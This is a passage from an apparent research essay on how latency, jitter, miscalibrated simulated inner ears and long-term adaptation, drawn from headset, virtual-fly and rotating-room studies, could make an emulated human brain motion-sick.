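Paul DiZio and James Lackner ran one of the early headset experiments, which St. Pierre, Banerjee and colleagues describe in *The effects of 0.2 Hz varying latency with 20–100 ms varying amplitude* (2015). People made 24 head movements of between 12 and 180 degrees in two minutes. They did this five times, with a minute's rest between rounds. They became sick at every delay tested, and sicker as the delay increased. Another team tested a flight simulator at delays from 67 to 533 milliseconds, and sickness rose significantly only at 533. A likely reason for the difference is that the simulator's screen is fixed, so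 turning one's head changes the view at once, however slow the computer is. In a headset the screens turn with the head, so the view changes only when the computer updates it.

Palmisano, Allison and Kim (2020) argue in *Cybersickness in Head-Mounted Displays* that sickness in headsets comes from the difference between the head's actual position and the position used to draw the picture. In the main experiment behind this claim, 30 people sat in a virtual room and nodded at 0.5 or 1 Hz for 12 seconds at a time. The software drew the room from old head readings, which raised the delay in steps from about 4 to about 204 milliseconds. After each 12-second trial, people rated their sickness from 0 to 20.

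The experimenters could then compute the gap at every moment by subtracting the older head direction from the current one, as in the formula for e(t). Average sickness rose almost linearly with the average gap. It rose both when the delay grew and when people nodded faster. A similar experiment with 14 people who turned their heads from side to side showed the same pattern.

This partly answers the main objection to sensory conflict theory, that nobody can measure what a brain expects, because the gap can be calculated from the head's movements and the delay alone. Palmisano and colleagues go further and propose that large gaps that change over time cause the sickness. Their data cannot separate the effect of a gap's size from the effect of its variation, because in a regular swing of the head the average gap, the largest gap and the amount by which the gap varies all rise in proportion.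 If one of them predicts sickness, the others must as well.

The gap also makes the room seem to sway. In *Perceived Scene Stability Predicts Presence and Cybersickness*, Kim and Palmisano (2019) found that people who saw the room as less stable also reported more sickness. People gave these ratings seconds after watching the room sway, so their answers may partly reflect an expectation that swaying rooms make people ill. Each exposure also lasted only 12 seconds, whereas the Navy's pilots usually took several minutes to fall ill.

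Other experimenters found no effect of a constant delay. Palmisano and colleagues list Draper and colleagues (2001) and Moss and Muth among them. Moss and Muth showed people live video of a laboratory through a headset, with either no added delay or an extra 200 milliseconds. St. Pierre and colleagues repeated that test with two groups of 30. Each person located named objects around the room, one every three seconds, in five two-minute trials. Their highest scores on the Navy's questionnaire averaged 24.2 with the system's own delay of 70 milliseconds and 27.4 with a delay of 270 milliseconds.

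The data from St. Pierre and colleagues are too uncertain to support their conclusion that constant delay on its own does not seem to increase sickness. Scores within each group varied so much that the 95 percent confidence interval for the difference between groups runs from about −12 to +18 points. The experiment could easily have missed an increase of 18 points, which would be larger than the standard deviation in the original Navy sample.

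Palmisano and colleagues suggest instead that the experiments without an effect used headsets that already had delays of 40 to 70 milliseconds before anyone added more. This fits poorly with their own results, because if sickness rises in a straight line up to 204 milliseconds, an increase from 70 to 270 should matter a great deal. The amount of head movement seems a better explanation. Someone who nods without pause has a gap nearly all the time, while someone who looks for an object every three seconds has one only during the turns. A result from Moss and colleagues (2011) fits this less well, since they found no effect of delay although people moved their heads a lot. But they also reported that the head movement itself caused sickness, and Stauffert, Niebling and Latoschik (2020) suggest in their review *Latency and Cybersickness* that this may have hidden an effect of the delay.

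Published limits for sickness therefore vary widely. Caserman, Martinussen and Göbel (2019), in *Effects of End-to-end Latency on User Experience*, cite one group that saw no symptoms even above 350 milliseconds and another that saw them above 40. A constant delay probably worsens sickness when people move their heads a lot, but there is no specific delay at which it starts. The emulated woman would look around all day, so the experiments with continuous movement are more relevant to her, though their once-a-second nodding is unlike everyday head movement.

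### When the delay keeps changing

Two further groups, again of 30 people each, showed the strongest effect in the experiment by St. Pierre and colleagues. (The article gives 40 per group, but 120 people split into four equal groups makes 30, which also matches its statistics.) For these groups the delay rose and fell around an average of 170 milliseconds, once every five seconds. It always moved between 70 and 270 milliseconds in one group, while in the other the size of the swing changed at random from cycle to cycle.

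| Delay | Average | Mean of the highest sickness scores |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 70 ms | 24.2 |
| Constant | 270 ms | 27.4 |
| Regular rise and fall | 170 ms | 34.5 |
| Irregular rise and fall | 170 ms | 60.8 |

The group with the irregular delay was by far the sickest, although its average delay was 100 milliseconds shorter than the long constant delay given to another group. Eleven of the 120 volunteers gave up before the end. Four of those felt faint in a way they said they never had before, and two lay down on the floor until it passed.

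Variation is worse, perhaps because it also changes the speed at which the picture turns. With a constant delay, the picture starts late but then turns at the right speed. If the delay changes at a rate d′, the picture turns at (1 − d′) times the head's earlier speed. In the regular condition, d′ reached 0.13, so the room turned up to 13 percent too fast or too slow, and the error reversed every two and a half seconds. A brain could learn to expect a picture that is always late, but it could probably learn less from one whose speed keeps changing, especially if the changes are irregular.

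How often the delay rises and falls may matter too. A later experiment with the same kind of headset found more sickness at 0.2 cycles a second than at 1, and 0.2 is in the range at which rocking ships make people ill. But when engineers measured a real head tracker, its delay drifted at 0.5 to 1 cycles a second, so the frequency that caused the most sickness in the laboratory may be lower than headsets normally produce. Stauffert and colleagues also point out that St. Pierre's group thought the size of the swings mattered more than their frequency, while the later experiment suggested the opposite.

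Brief spikes in delay can be enough to make people sicker. In a 2018 experiment described by Palmisano and colleagues, people searched a virtual scene in a headset with a delay of about 36 milliseconds. For half of them, the software also held back the head-tracking readings at random moments, by 2 to 61 milliseconds. That group became significantly sicker. Stauffert, who led the experiment, concluded in his thesis only that such spikes "can contribute to cybersickness", the usual name for sickness from virtual reality.

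Such variation in lag, known as jitter, can occur even when every component works properly. In their review, Stauffert and colleagues attribute much of it to components that run in separate loops at different rates. If a sensor delivers 90.2 readings a second and a screen shows 90 pictures, the age of the latest reading drifts by 11 milliseconds and then jumps back every five seconds. That is about a twentieth of the variation St. Pierre and colleagues used, and may be harmless. But the separate engines that Sandberg and Bostrom proposed for the senses could drift in this way between sight and balance unless someone synchronised them.

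### Why good headsets still make people sick

Cybersickness is still common even though newer headsets have less delay, which suggests that delay is not its main cause. Palmisano and colleagues report that in their own studies with modern headsets and commercial games, more than 80 percent of people felt at least some sickness within 10 to 15 minutes. Severe reactions are much rarer. In one study of 1,028 students, 15 vomited during or after a session.

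*Beyond the Lab* (Gottsacker, Bruder and colleagues, 2026) has the largest recent sample, with 263 people who took a virtual fairground ride at home in their own Meta Quest headsets. The ride lasted up to eight minutes, turned faster every 30 seconds, and stopped early for anyone who rated their sickness at 10 out of 10. It stopped early for 130 people (49 percent), half of them within four minutes. The researchers designed the ride to make people sick and told participants so beforehand, so the results can't be used to estimate sickness in ordinary use. They did not vary the delay, but they checked that the ride ran at a steady frame rate on each type of headset.

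People watched this ride passively from a chair in a living room, and the view whirled around while their inner ears sensed no matching motion. Reducing the delay cannot remove that conflict. Palmisano and colleagues count it as another mismatch between the real head and the virtual one. They add calibration errors as a further cause, in which the view turns slightly more or less than the head. Penner and colleagues mention lens distortion and tracking errors.

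An emulation has an advantage over a headset user because its makers can compute what the inner ear would register on a fairground ride and send that to the brain along with the picture. The emulation could then get sick on the ride only as people do at a real fair. Since so much headset sickness comes from moving through a virtual world while sitting still, the rates in headsets probably overstate the danger for an emulation with a working simulated inner ear. Calibration errors and jitter would still affect it as much as they affect headset users.

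In Gottsacker and colleagues' study, older people reported less sickness, scoring 0.65 points lower on the Navy's questionnaire for each year of age, or about 20 points lower over thirty years. This matches the surveys of travellers but not the driving simulator study, in which older people fared worse. However, everyone in Gottsacker's sample owned a headset, and most were experienced users. Older people who felt ill when they first tried a headset may never have bought one.

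### Getting used to a constant delay

Warburton and colleagues cite experiments in which people followed a moving target by hand and learned to cope with an added delay. This shows that people can adapt a skill to lag, but not that they would also feel less sick. The headset sessions were far too short to test whether they would. St. Pierre's volunteers moved their heads for ten minutes in all, and Penner's spent about twenty minutes at each delay.

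Sensory conflict theory predicts that the sickness will stop once the brain has fully learned to expect a picture a tenth of a second late, because it no longer registers a conflict. The gap that Palmisano and colleagues measure would not shrink with learning, because it depends only on the delay and the head's movement. A theory based on that gap therefore predicts that the sickness will continue. If people in a headset with a fixed delay moved their heads just as much after several days and felt well, the gap could not be the whole cause. Their eyes would still start to turn before the picture moved, so the view would blur at the start of every quick turn.

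Removing the delay might bring the symptoms back. On the emulated woman's first day, the start of each turn brought a conflict of +50 degrees a second, because the view stood still. After complete adaptation, her brain would expect the view to stand still for the first tenth of a second. If an engineer then removed the delay overnight, the view would move at once and the conflict would be −50 degrees a second, equally large but in the opposite direction. This follows from the theory, but the headset experiments did not test it. Penner and colleagues switched people between delays within a session, but they varied the order to spread any after-effects over all the conditions.

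A delay can also interfere with other learning. People wearing prisms that shift their view to one side soon learn to reach correctly again, but Warburton and colleagues cite evidence that a delay of only 50 milliseconds reduces this learning. A new emulation may have to get used to arms of a slightly different length or weight. If she sees her hands move with a delay, an error she would otherwise have overcome in days might last much longer.

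Delay may also weaken her sense that she controls her own movements. Psychologists often explain this sense as the result of a comparison, much like the one in conflict theory, between what a movement does and what the brain predicted from the command. When the two match, the movement feels like one's own. If her hand follows her intention a tenth of a second late, the match is worse, and the hand might come to feel like a tool or like somebody else's. The headset experiments asked about "presence", the feeling of being in the virtual place, rather than this sense of control. In the study by Kim and Palmisano, people who saw the room as less stable felt less present in it, and *Using event-related brain potentials to evaluate motor-auditory latencies in virtual reality* describes a consensus that strong delays reduce presence.

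Feeling little presence in a virtual room is very different from derealization, because the visitor usually still feels present in the laboratory. The emulated woman has no other room to feel present in, so the same delay could affect her differently, and experiments on people who can take the headset off cannot show how.

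## A fly brain model in a simulated body: where mismatches would arise in an emulation

Someone wearing a headset still has a real inner ear, real muscles and a real floor. An emulation has none of these, so software must supply every signal. The closest thing to such an emulation that anyone has built is a model of a fruit fly's brain in a simulated fly body. It shows concretely how brain, body and world exchange signals and where the exchange could go wrong, though it doesn't test whether an emulation would get sick.

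### Eon's fly

In March 2026, Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walks across sand towards slices of banana, stops to clean dust off its antennae, then walks on and eats. According to the company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), it built the fly mostly from parts that other researchers had published.

The brain is a 2024 model by Philip Shiu, now at Eon, and his colleagues. It has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections, taken from a connectome, a map of a brain's neurons and the synapses between them. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, gradually leaks the total away, and fires if the total reaches a threshold. The model largely leaves out learning, hormones and states such as hunger.

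The body is NeuroMechFly, which another group made from an X-ray scan of a real fly. It has 87 joints, and a physics program called MuJoCo computes its movements and its contact with the ground.

Brain and body work in a loop. When something happens in the virtual world, such as a foot touching sugar, the matching sensory neurons are activated and the brain model computes a response. The software then reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain towards the body, and passes on simple instructions such as walking forward or turning left. Controllers in the body turn these instructions into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds, which Eon Systems says "may be too slow for some behaviors".

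Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly a taste of sugar drives the sensory neurons and how sharply a given firing rate turns the fly. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, and Eon uses only a handful. A separate model of the visual system sends signals into the brain, but the company calls them "decorative" because they hardly affect what the fly does. If the visual input froze or arrived late, the fly in the video would presumably walk much as before. Eon's account covers taste, smell, touch and sight but doesn't mention a sense of balance.

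### Why critics would not call it an upload

A few days after the video appeared, Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, wrote that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that the brain model produces very little of the behaviour in the video. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord, turn commands into coordinated steps. Eon's model has no nerve cord, and ready-made controllers coordinate the steps instead. A short script that made the fly groom when dusty, feed on sugar and otherwise walk forward would produce much the same video.

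Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that such controllers can turn even a noisy or badly timed brain signal into a normal-looking step. When that happens, errors in the brain model don't show in the simulated fly's movements. The foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, wants to see whether the model's neurons fire in the same patterns as a living fly's.

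To make a related point, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her team connected a model of a nematode worm's nervous system to a fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate between the two. The fly body walked. In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Shiu concedes that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly". Andregg has replied that uploading comes in levels. The critics answer that, by that standard, Shiu's 2024 model was already a partial upload before it had a body.

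The worm experiment may not apply directly to Eon's fly. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used deep reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, to join the parts, but Eon describes setting the connections by hand, linking to controllers that had learned by imitating real flies. Outsiders could not check which account was right at the time because, as The Decoder noted, Eon had not released the code that joins brain to body.

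Later work has made the general worry more serious. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, put a network that included the nerve cord into the NeuroMechFly body. Their fly found 95 percent of the odour sources in its arenas, while flies with shuffled wiring found 18 percent. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt their system. His version found about 23 of the 32 sources, but only 2, no better than a random walk, when he switched off a hand-written rule that slowed the legs on the side with more odour. The brain supplied only one number to this rule, and when he held that number constant, a fly with a damaged brain navigated as well as an intact one. His rebuild scored lower than the original and filled gaps in its description with his own choices, so it does not settle what happened in the original,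 but it shows that a rule in the interface can produce behaviour that observers credit to the brain.

The same could happen with an emulated person. If her simulated body balanced itself, she might walk in a straight line while her brain received badly conflicting signals, and her makers would see none of the unsteadiness that often comes with motion sickness. The automatic corrections could also make her sicker, because they would move her body in ways her brain had not commanded and could not predict.

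Nobody has shown that Eon's fly is an emulation by this inquiry's starting definition, because nobody has compared its internal activity with a living fly's. Mineault wrote in September 2026 that making a full loop from sensation to movement work in an intact connectome was still a research problem.

### The delay that a 15-millisecond step adds

The delay a time step adds depends on the order in which the software updates brain and body. For example, the software might read the senses only at the end of each step and hold those values until the end of the next.

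The software could run the brain before the body. In that order, it reads the senses at time zero, runs the brain for 15 milliseconds, and then runs the body through the same 15 milliseconds under the brain's commands. If the brain issues a command at 4 milliseconds, the effect reaches its senses at 15, 11 milliseconds later. The delay ranges from 0 to 15 milliseconds, depending on when in the step the brain issues the command, and averages 7.5.

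Brain and body can also run side by side and exchange signals only at the end of each step. The command issued at 4 milliseconds then reaches the body at 15, and its effect reaches the brain at 30, 26 milliseconds after the command was issued. Delays range from 15 to 30 milliseconds and average 22.5. For a step of length T, the average delay is T/2 if the brain goes first and 3T/2 if the two run side by side. Eon's description fits the brain-first order better, though it leaves out how the two clocks line up.

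The step also makes smooth movements jerky. If a head turns at 50 degrees a second, the senses register a jump of 0.75 degrees every 15 milliseconds and no change in between.

Muñoz Arias used much shorter steps. He updated the neurons every 0.1 milliseconds and the senses every millisecond, so his loop adds only about half a millisecond of delay.

Some fly behaviour is too fast for Eon's 15-millisecond step. In the network that Minnick and colleagues built, a signal about an approaching object reached the descending neurons within 6 milliseconds. A flying fly beats its wings about 200 times a second, and if something sets it spinning, the spin drops by half within about two wingbeats, or 10 milliseconds. With a 15-millisecond step, the brain might not receive a signal about the spin until most of it was over. Eon's fly does not have this problem with spins because it only walks.

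For an emulated human, delays of 15 to 30 milliseconds are mostly below what people notice in a wholly virtual scene. But they would slow the vestibulo-ocular reflex, which normally starts within 5 to 10 milliseconds. This would happen if the inner ear and eye muscles were simulated as part of the body, the reflex pathway as part of the brain, and the two ran in parallel. The brain would receive the signal from a head turn at the end of the step in which the turn began, and the eyes would receive their command at the end of the next step. The eyes would therefore start to move 15 to 30 milliseconds after the head, and the view would blur at the start of every quick turn.

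### Lockstep: when the brain waits

In lockstep, the brain, body and world all finish one time step before any of them starts the next, so slow hardware adds no delay that the emulation could feel. Sandberg and Bostrom assumed something like this when they wrote that the world of a slow emulation would be slowed to match, which would also reduce the computing power needed per second.

In a 2005 simulation described in their roadmap, Eugene Izhikevich ran a network of 100 billion neurons on 27 processors, and one second of its activity took 50 days to compute. If a network that slow had a body and exchanged signals with it in lockstep every 15 milliseconds of simulated time, the engineers would wait 18 hours for each exchange. The delay in simulated time would still be only the few milliseconds that the step adds. A power cut midway through a head turn would add no simulated delay either,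 provided that brain, body and world all resumed from the same moment.

Lockstep does not remove delays that are part of the program. If the software that draws the room always delivers the previous picture, the view is one picture late however fast the computer runs. A picture that updates 30 times per emulated second can be up to 33 emulated milliseconds old.

### Free running: when the brain does not wait

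A free-running emulation carries on while signals are on their way. If it runs at s times normal speed, and a signal takes d seconds to arrive by an outside clock, then s × d seconds of emulated time pass in the meantime:

felt delay = s × d

Speed also changes how often pictures arrive and how fast outside events seem to happen.

| Running speed | Felt delay when the outside delay is 40 ms | Pictures per emulated second from a camera that takes 90 a second | How long a one-second fall seems to last |
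|---|---|---|---|
| one-tenth | 4 ms | 900 | 0.1 s |
| normal | 40 ms | 90 | 1 s |
| 10 times | 400 ms | 9 | 10 s |
| 100 times | 4 s | 0.9 | 100 s |

An emulation with a robot body has to run continuously, because the physical world can't be paused while a computer catches up. At 100 times normal speed, if the emulated woman turned her head, she would see nothing move for what felt like four seconds. At one-tenth speed, she would hardly notice the delay, but if the robot tripped, she would have what felt like a tenth of a second to catch herself.

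Gravity would also be mismatched. In t seconds, an object falls ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity. For an emulation running at speed s, the same fall lasts s × t seconds, so the object seems to accelerate at g/s². At one-tenth speed, that is 100 times normal gravity.

The software would therefore have to convert the robot's motion readings for her inner ear. For rotation, it only has to multiply the robot's turning speed by ten. For movement in a straight line, it would have to multiply the acceleration by 100 to match what she sees. But the robot's accelerometer, like the otolith organs, responds to acceleration and gravity together. If the software multiplied the whole reading by 100, she would feel 100 times her normal weight. If it didn't scale the reading, her weight would feel normal but every movement would feel 100 times too weak. The software would have to separate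 gravity from the rest of the reading, and any mistake would make her feel tilted. A robot body therefore suits an emulation that runs at close to normal speed.

Distance causes similar problems in a virtual world. Suppose the emulation runs in one city, the program for its world runs in another, and signals take 40 milliseconds to go there and back. If the distant program also computes her body and her view, what she sees will lag whenever she turns her head. Her makers can avoid this by running her body and the room around her next to her brain and in step with it. Only signals from elsewhere would then arrive late. Other people might answer her after a pause, as on a bad telephone line, but the signals from her own eyes and inner ears would match. Physical contact would be harder, because a late handshake would push her arm when she no longer expected it. No engineering can remove this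 delay completely, since light takes almost 7 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres and back. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would experience those 7 milliseconds as about two-thirds of a second.

A shared world cannot keep pace with two emulations that run at different speeds. If one runs at normal speed and the other ten times faster, and their shared room keeps pace with the slower one, the faster one sees things fall as if gravity were a hundredth of normal. Her arms would also seem to move slowly if the room's program moved them. The simplest solution is for both to run at the same speed while they are together.

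Changes in speed can also turn a constant delay into jitter. If a busy computer makes a free-running emulation vary between 80 and 120 percent of normal speed, a steady delay of 40 milliseconds in real time will vary between 32 and 48 milliseconds in the emulation's time. The outside world would also seem to slow down and speed up.

### A simulated inner ear is cheap but needs calibration

Sandberg and Bostrom thought balance signals would take little computation to simulate because they depend only on the fluid in the semicircular canals and the effects of gravity on the otolith organs.

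The standard model of a canal, which goes back to the physiologist Wilhelm Steinhausen in the early 1930s, treats it as a heavily damped pendulum:

I·x″ + B·x′ + K·x = I·α

Here x is the angle by which the fluid lags behind the canal, x′ and x″ are its speed and acceleration, and α is the head's angular acceleration in the plane of the canal. I is the inertia of the fluid, B is its friction, and K is the stiffness of the cupula, the membrane that the fluid bends.

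Because the friction is so strong, the fluid's lag builds up within a few thousandths of a second, while the cupula takes several seconds to spring back. For all but the fastest movements, the model reduces to

dr/dt = g·dω/dt − r/τ

where ω is the speed of the head's rotation about the canal's axis and r is the signal the canal sends. The gain g (here not gravity) sets the strength of the signal, and the time constant τ, equal to B/K, sets how slowly it fades. If the head suddenly starts to turn and keeps turning at a constant speed, r starts at g × ω and then fades as e^(−t/τ), as described earlier.

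A computer needs about five arithmetic operations to update this equation, or 30,000 per emulated second for six canals updated 1,000 times each. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that a human brain modelled as a network of spiking neurons would need 10^18 operations a second. Converting the result into impulses for tens of thousands of nerve fibres would take more operations, but still very few by comparison. The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* lists the interaction of fluids with solid parts among the things that simulators like MuJoCo cannot yet compute quickly. The equation removes the need to simulate the fluid in detail, so the roadmap was right about the amount of computation required.

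The equation still needs the correct values for one particular brain. Suppose the emulated woman's brain developed with a gain of 1 and a time constant of 5 seconds, and she turns steadily at 50 degrees a second. The table gives the conflict, which is the difference in degrees a second between the signal she gets and the one her brain has learned to expect.

| Error in the simulated canals | At the start | After half a second | After 7 seconds |
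|---|---|---|---|
| Gain 10 percent too low | 5.0 | 4.5 | 1.2 |
| Time constant of 10 seconds instead of 5 | 0 | 2.3 | 12.5 |
| Axis tilted by 10 degrees | 8.7 | 7.9 | 2.1 |

The wrong gain causes a conflict in every turn. The reflex would move her eyes at 45 degrees a second instead of 50. Unless her eyes tracked the view well enough to compensate, the view would slip by 5 degrees a second, fast enough for the room to seem to move.

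With the wrong time constant, ordinary turns of the head would feel almost normal. The fault would appear when she danced, sat on a swivel chair or drove round a long bend, so engineers who tested only quick turns would miss it. Running the canal model on the wrong clock is an easy way to make this mistake. If the emulation runs at one-tenth speed and the canals use outside time, the signal fades with a time constant of half an emulated second. After a one-second turn, 14 percent of the signal would be left instead of 82 percent.

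A tilted axis produces a false sense of tipping over. When she turned her head to the side at 50 degrees a second, the canals would also signal a roll of 8.7 degrees a second. Her eyes, neck and otolith organs would register no roll. An engineer who checked only the sideways signal would find it 1.5 percent too weak and might accept it.

The correct values may be hard to find. The inner ears lie in the bone of the skull, so a scan of the brain alone would not include them. Published values of τ vary, so an average could be wrong for a particular person.

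Flies provide some evidence that a balance organ has to match the individual brain. They sense rotation with halteres, small beating organs behind the wings. Muñoz Arias connected simulated halteres to the connectomes of one female and one male fly. In the male, signals from the halteres alone drove the flight muscles hard enough to produce 1.3 times the lift needed to support its weight. In the female, the wings stopped. He traced the difference to stronger connections between the halteres and the flight muscles in the male. With only one animal of each sex, he could not tell whether the cause was sex, individual variation or errors in the connectomes.

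Muñoz Arias's simulated halteres also show that a balance signal can pass a simple test and fail in use. In open-loop tests, where the fly's responses did not change its movement, the halteres drove the steering muscles in the right direction to oppose a roll. In closed-loop tests, where the responses did change its movement, the halteres failed to correct disturbances. This was partly because the simulated body lost half its rotation in about half a wingbeat, compared with two wingbeats in real flies. But in the free-flight tests, he cancelled part of this damping to match real flies, and the fly still tipped over within a quarter of a second. Something else was missing, perhaps electrical connections between neurons that the connectomes do not record.

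### Six kinds of fault

The ways in which a simulated body could mislead a brain fall into six kinds, and more than one can occur at once.

| Fault | Possible cause | What the emulated woman might notice when she turns her head |
|---|---|---|
| Constant delay | A long time step or a distant computer | The view starts and stops late by the same amount each time |
| Jitter | Senses computed at different rates, or changes in running speed | The lag varies and the room turns unevenly |
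| Wrong gain | Poorly calibrated canals or muscles | The turn feels larger or smaller than it looks |
| Missing signal | A sense that nobody programmed, or one that has crashed | One sense registers no turn at all |
| Sudden jump | Lost data, or a backup of the body from a different moment than the brain | The room is suddenly somewhere else |
| Broken physics | A physics step that is too long, or an error in how objects collide | She slides, sinks into the floor or feels pulled to one side |

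A wrong time constant or axis is a calibration error like a wrong gain, though it shows up in different movements.

Several of these faults have already occurred in fly models. Muñoz Arias's flies walked with the signals that report leg position switched off. Their visual input had been computed in advance for a stationary fly, so their own movements did not change what they saw. In an emulated person, that would be a severe conflict at every step. But a mismatch becomes sensory conflict only in a brain that predicts what its senses should register, and these fly models were not built to test for such predictions.

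He also found that with a physics step of 0.1 milliseconds, a numerical error made a body driven by electric motors drift sideways. In most of his later work he used a step ten times shorter and checked that the energy going into each simulated muscle matched the energy coming out. The same check could reveal some faults in a human body model, but it could miss a late image or a tilted semicircular canal, since these can occur without any error in the energy.

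Muscles can also have the wrong gain. In his experiments, a reflex that resists a push on the leg still worked after 39 of 40 changes to the simulated muscles and motors, but walking speed ranged from about 5 to 14 millimetres a second for the same kind of command. Someone who tested only the reflex would conclude that the body worked, even though a brain used to the fastest version would move less than half as far as it expected with each command in the slowest.

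In the simple model of accumulating conflict described earlier, a room that suddenly jumps by 30 degrees adds as much conflict as three head turns with the picture lagging by a tenth of a second. One jump would probably startle the emulated woman more than it sickened her, but a fault that caused a jump every few seconds could both startle and sicken her.

Some errors might pass unnoticed. Sandberg and Bostrom cite evidence that people can overlook a 20 percent change in an object's length when they are not paying attention to it, and a 3 percent change when they are. They took this to suggest that a simulated world need not be perfect. That is reasonable for lengths, but less so for timing and balance. In the headset experiments, people caught fewer balls at a delay they did not mind, so an emulation might not complain even if its body was not working properly.

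## Rotating rooms, reversing goggles and a week in a headset: what happens when the conflict lasts

The Navy's pilots could leave their simulators after each session, but an emulation might have to live with a fault for years. The closest human comparison is with young men who spent up to twelve days in a room that rotated almost continuously.

### A room that turns ten times a minute

The room stood at the naval air station in Pensacola, where the hover trainer had made its users ill a few years before. *Observations on human subjects living in a "slow rotation room"* (Graybiel, Clark and Zarriello, 1960) describes people who lived in it for two days at a time. NASA was considering spacecraft that would spin to create artificial gravity and wanted to know whether crews could bear it. The Navy historian André Sobocinski describes a plywood room 15 feet across, with padded walls, an electric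 stove, canned food, books, and a bin that residents threw tennis balls into as a test.

A room that turns ten times a minute rotates at 60 degrees a second. A man who sat still in it soon stopped feeling the rotation because the signal from his semicircular canals faded, and the room looked stationary because it turned with him. He could even turn his head left and right without trouble. Graybiel calls this a "free movement" in *Angular Velocities, Angular Accelerations, and Coriolis Accelerations*, since the head turns in the same plane as the room.

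Tilting the head was another matter. Suppose the room turns anticlockwise, seen from above, and the man tips his head 45 degrees towards his right shoulder. The canals that sense left and right turns move partly out of the plane in which the room is turning, and the canals that sense nodding move partly into it. If Ω is the speed of the room and φ the angle of the tilt, the two signals change by

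left-right turning: Ω(cos φ − 1) = 60 × (0.71 − 1) ≈ −18 degrees a second

nodding: Ω sin φ = 60 × 0.71 ≈ 42 degrees a second

The canals therefore signal that he is tumbling forwards and turning to the right. Together these signals amount to a false rotation of 46 degrees a second about a slanting axis. If this decays with a time constant of five seconds, it would fall to 17 degrees a second after five seconds and 6 after ten. Meanwhile he sees a still room, and his otolith organs register that his head has tilted and stopped. When he sits up again, he feels as if he is tumbling backwards.

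In the simple model of accumulating conflict, one such tilt adds 46 × 5 = 230 degrees, compared with 10 for one turn of the emulated woman's head when the picture is a tenth of a second late. Most people can make only a few of these tilts before they become severely sick, according to Lackner's 2014 review, *Motion sickness*. The rotation also disturbs reaching. By the formula in Graybiel's chapter, it pushes a hand moving at one metre a second sideways with a force of about a fifth of the hand's weight.

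### Twelve days aboard

In *Habituation to Complex Vestibular Stimulation in Man*, Fred Guedry (1965) reports testing nine men before and after they spent twelve days in a room rotating at this speed. The men were between 19 and 25 years old, and eight were officers in flight training. The room stopped three or four times a day, usually for five minutes or less, and the men had to keep still during the stops so that they would not get used to a stationary room again.

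For the first three days, some of the nine participants were so sick that they avoided moving and took little part in the tests. Some lay down for several days and made only necessary movements, while others walked about despite frequent nausea and vomiting. After about the third day, all nine moved around freely without nausea.

The sickness therefore ended while the room was still turning, as conflict theory predicts if the brain learns what each movement will feel like. The subjects were nine fit young men, most of whom the Navy had already chosen to fly, so they don't represent people in general. People who give up aviation because of airsickness would probably have done worse. But 10 turns a minute was also a harsh test. In other runs at Pensacola, which lasted four days at 4 turns a minute, the investigators expected only mild symptoms.

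After the run, Guedry tested what the men had learned by having them tilt their heads in the dark while sitting in a rotating chair. In some tests the chair turned in the same direction as the room, and in others it turned in the opposite direction or stood still.

| Time after the run | Chair turning the same way as the room | Chair turning the opposite way | Chair standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
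| Within two hours | Seven of eight men felt no false rotation | Six of eight felt it at least as strongly as before the run | The eyes of nearly all moved as if the head were tumbling, in the opposite direction to the original illusion |
| Two days | Weak false rotation | Weaker than before the run | No such eye movements |
| Three weeks | False rotation partly back, without nausea | Much the same | |
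| Three months (four men) | Close to the original strength for one man, weaker for three | Much the same | |

In the first two hours after the room stopped, the men were still correcting for its rotation. An emulated woman who had adapted to a delayed picture should have the same kind of trouble if an engineer suddenly removed the delay. Nausea, and occasionally vomiting, also came back in some people after long stays in the room. The men's corrections disappeared within two days, presumably because they caused errors with every ordinary head movement.

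A second change lasted longer. Two days after the run, head tilts had less effect in either direction, and some of this protection was still there after three weeks. Three of the first four men had felt nauseated within two hours of first boarding the room. When they went back for a two-hour ride three weeks after the run, none had any symptoms. Eight other men, who took the chair tests at the same intervals without living in the room, showed no comparable change.

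The men's adaptation was also quite narrow. Their eyes responded almost as strongly as before when the whole chair sped up or slowed down, so the twelve days had not simply dulled the inner ear. In an earlier experiment that Guedry describes, people in the rotating room tilted their heads a hundred times or more to one side only, and their reactions declined much more on that side. An emulated person might likewise get used to a faulty balance signal while walking and looking around, but then feel sick the first time she lay down or did a handstand.

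People can also avoid most of the days of sickness if the rotation speeds up gradually. In *Rapid Vestibular Adaptation in a Rotating Environment*, Graybiel and Wood (1968) raised the speed in steps of one turn a minute, up to ten, while six men made set head movements at each speed. Lackner reports that this method has brought people to 25 turns a minute and more without any symptoms. Some of them could then move between a rotating and a stationary room without getting sick in either, as if they had learned two sets of expectations and switched between them. A later review, *Artificial gravity as a countermeasure for mitigating physiological deconditioning*, calls the rotation limits proposed in the 1960s overly conservative.

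### Goggles that reverse left and right

Goggles with prisms that swap left and right can produce an even more extreme conflict. When the wearer's head turns to the right, the view moves to the right as well. If the head turns at 50 degrees a second, the brain expects the view to move left at that speed, but it moves right instead, a conflict of 100 degrees a second that lasts for the whole turn.

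Reversing goggles make the image slip across the retina when the head turns, and the vestibulo-ocular reflex makes the slip worse. If the head turns right at 50 degrees a second, the reflex turns the eyes left at 50 while the view through the goggles moves right at 50, so the image slips at 100. Switching off the reflex would halve the slip. The slip would stop only if the eyes turned in the same direction as the head, the reverse of what they have done since infancy.

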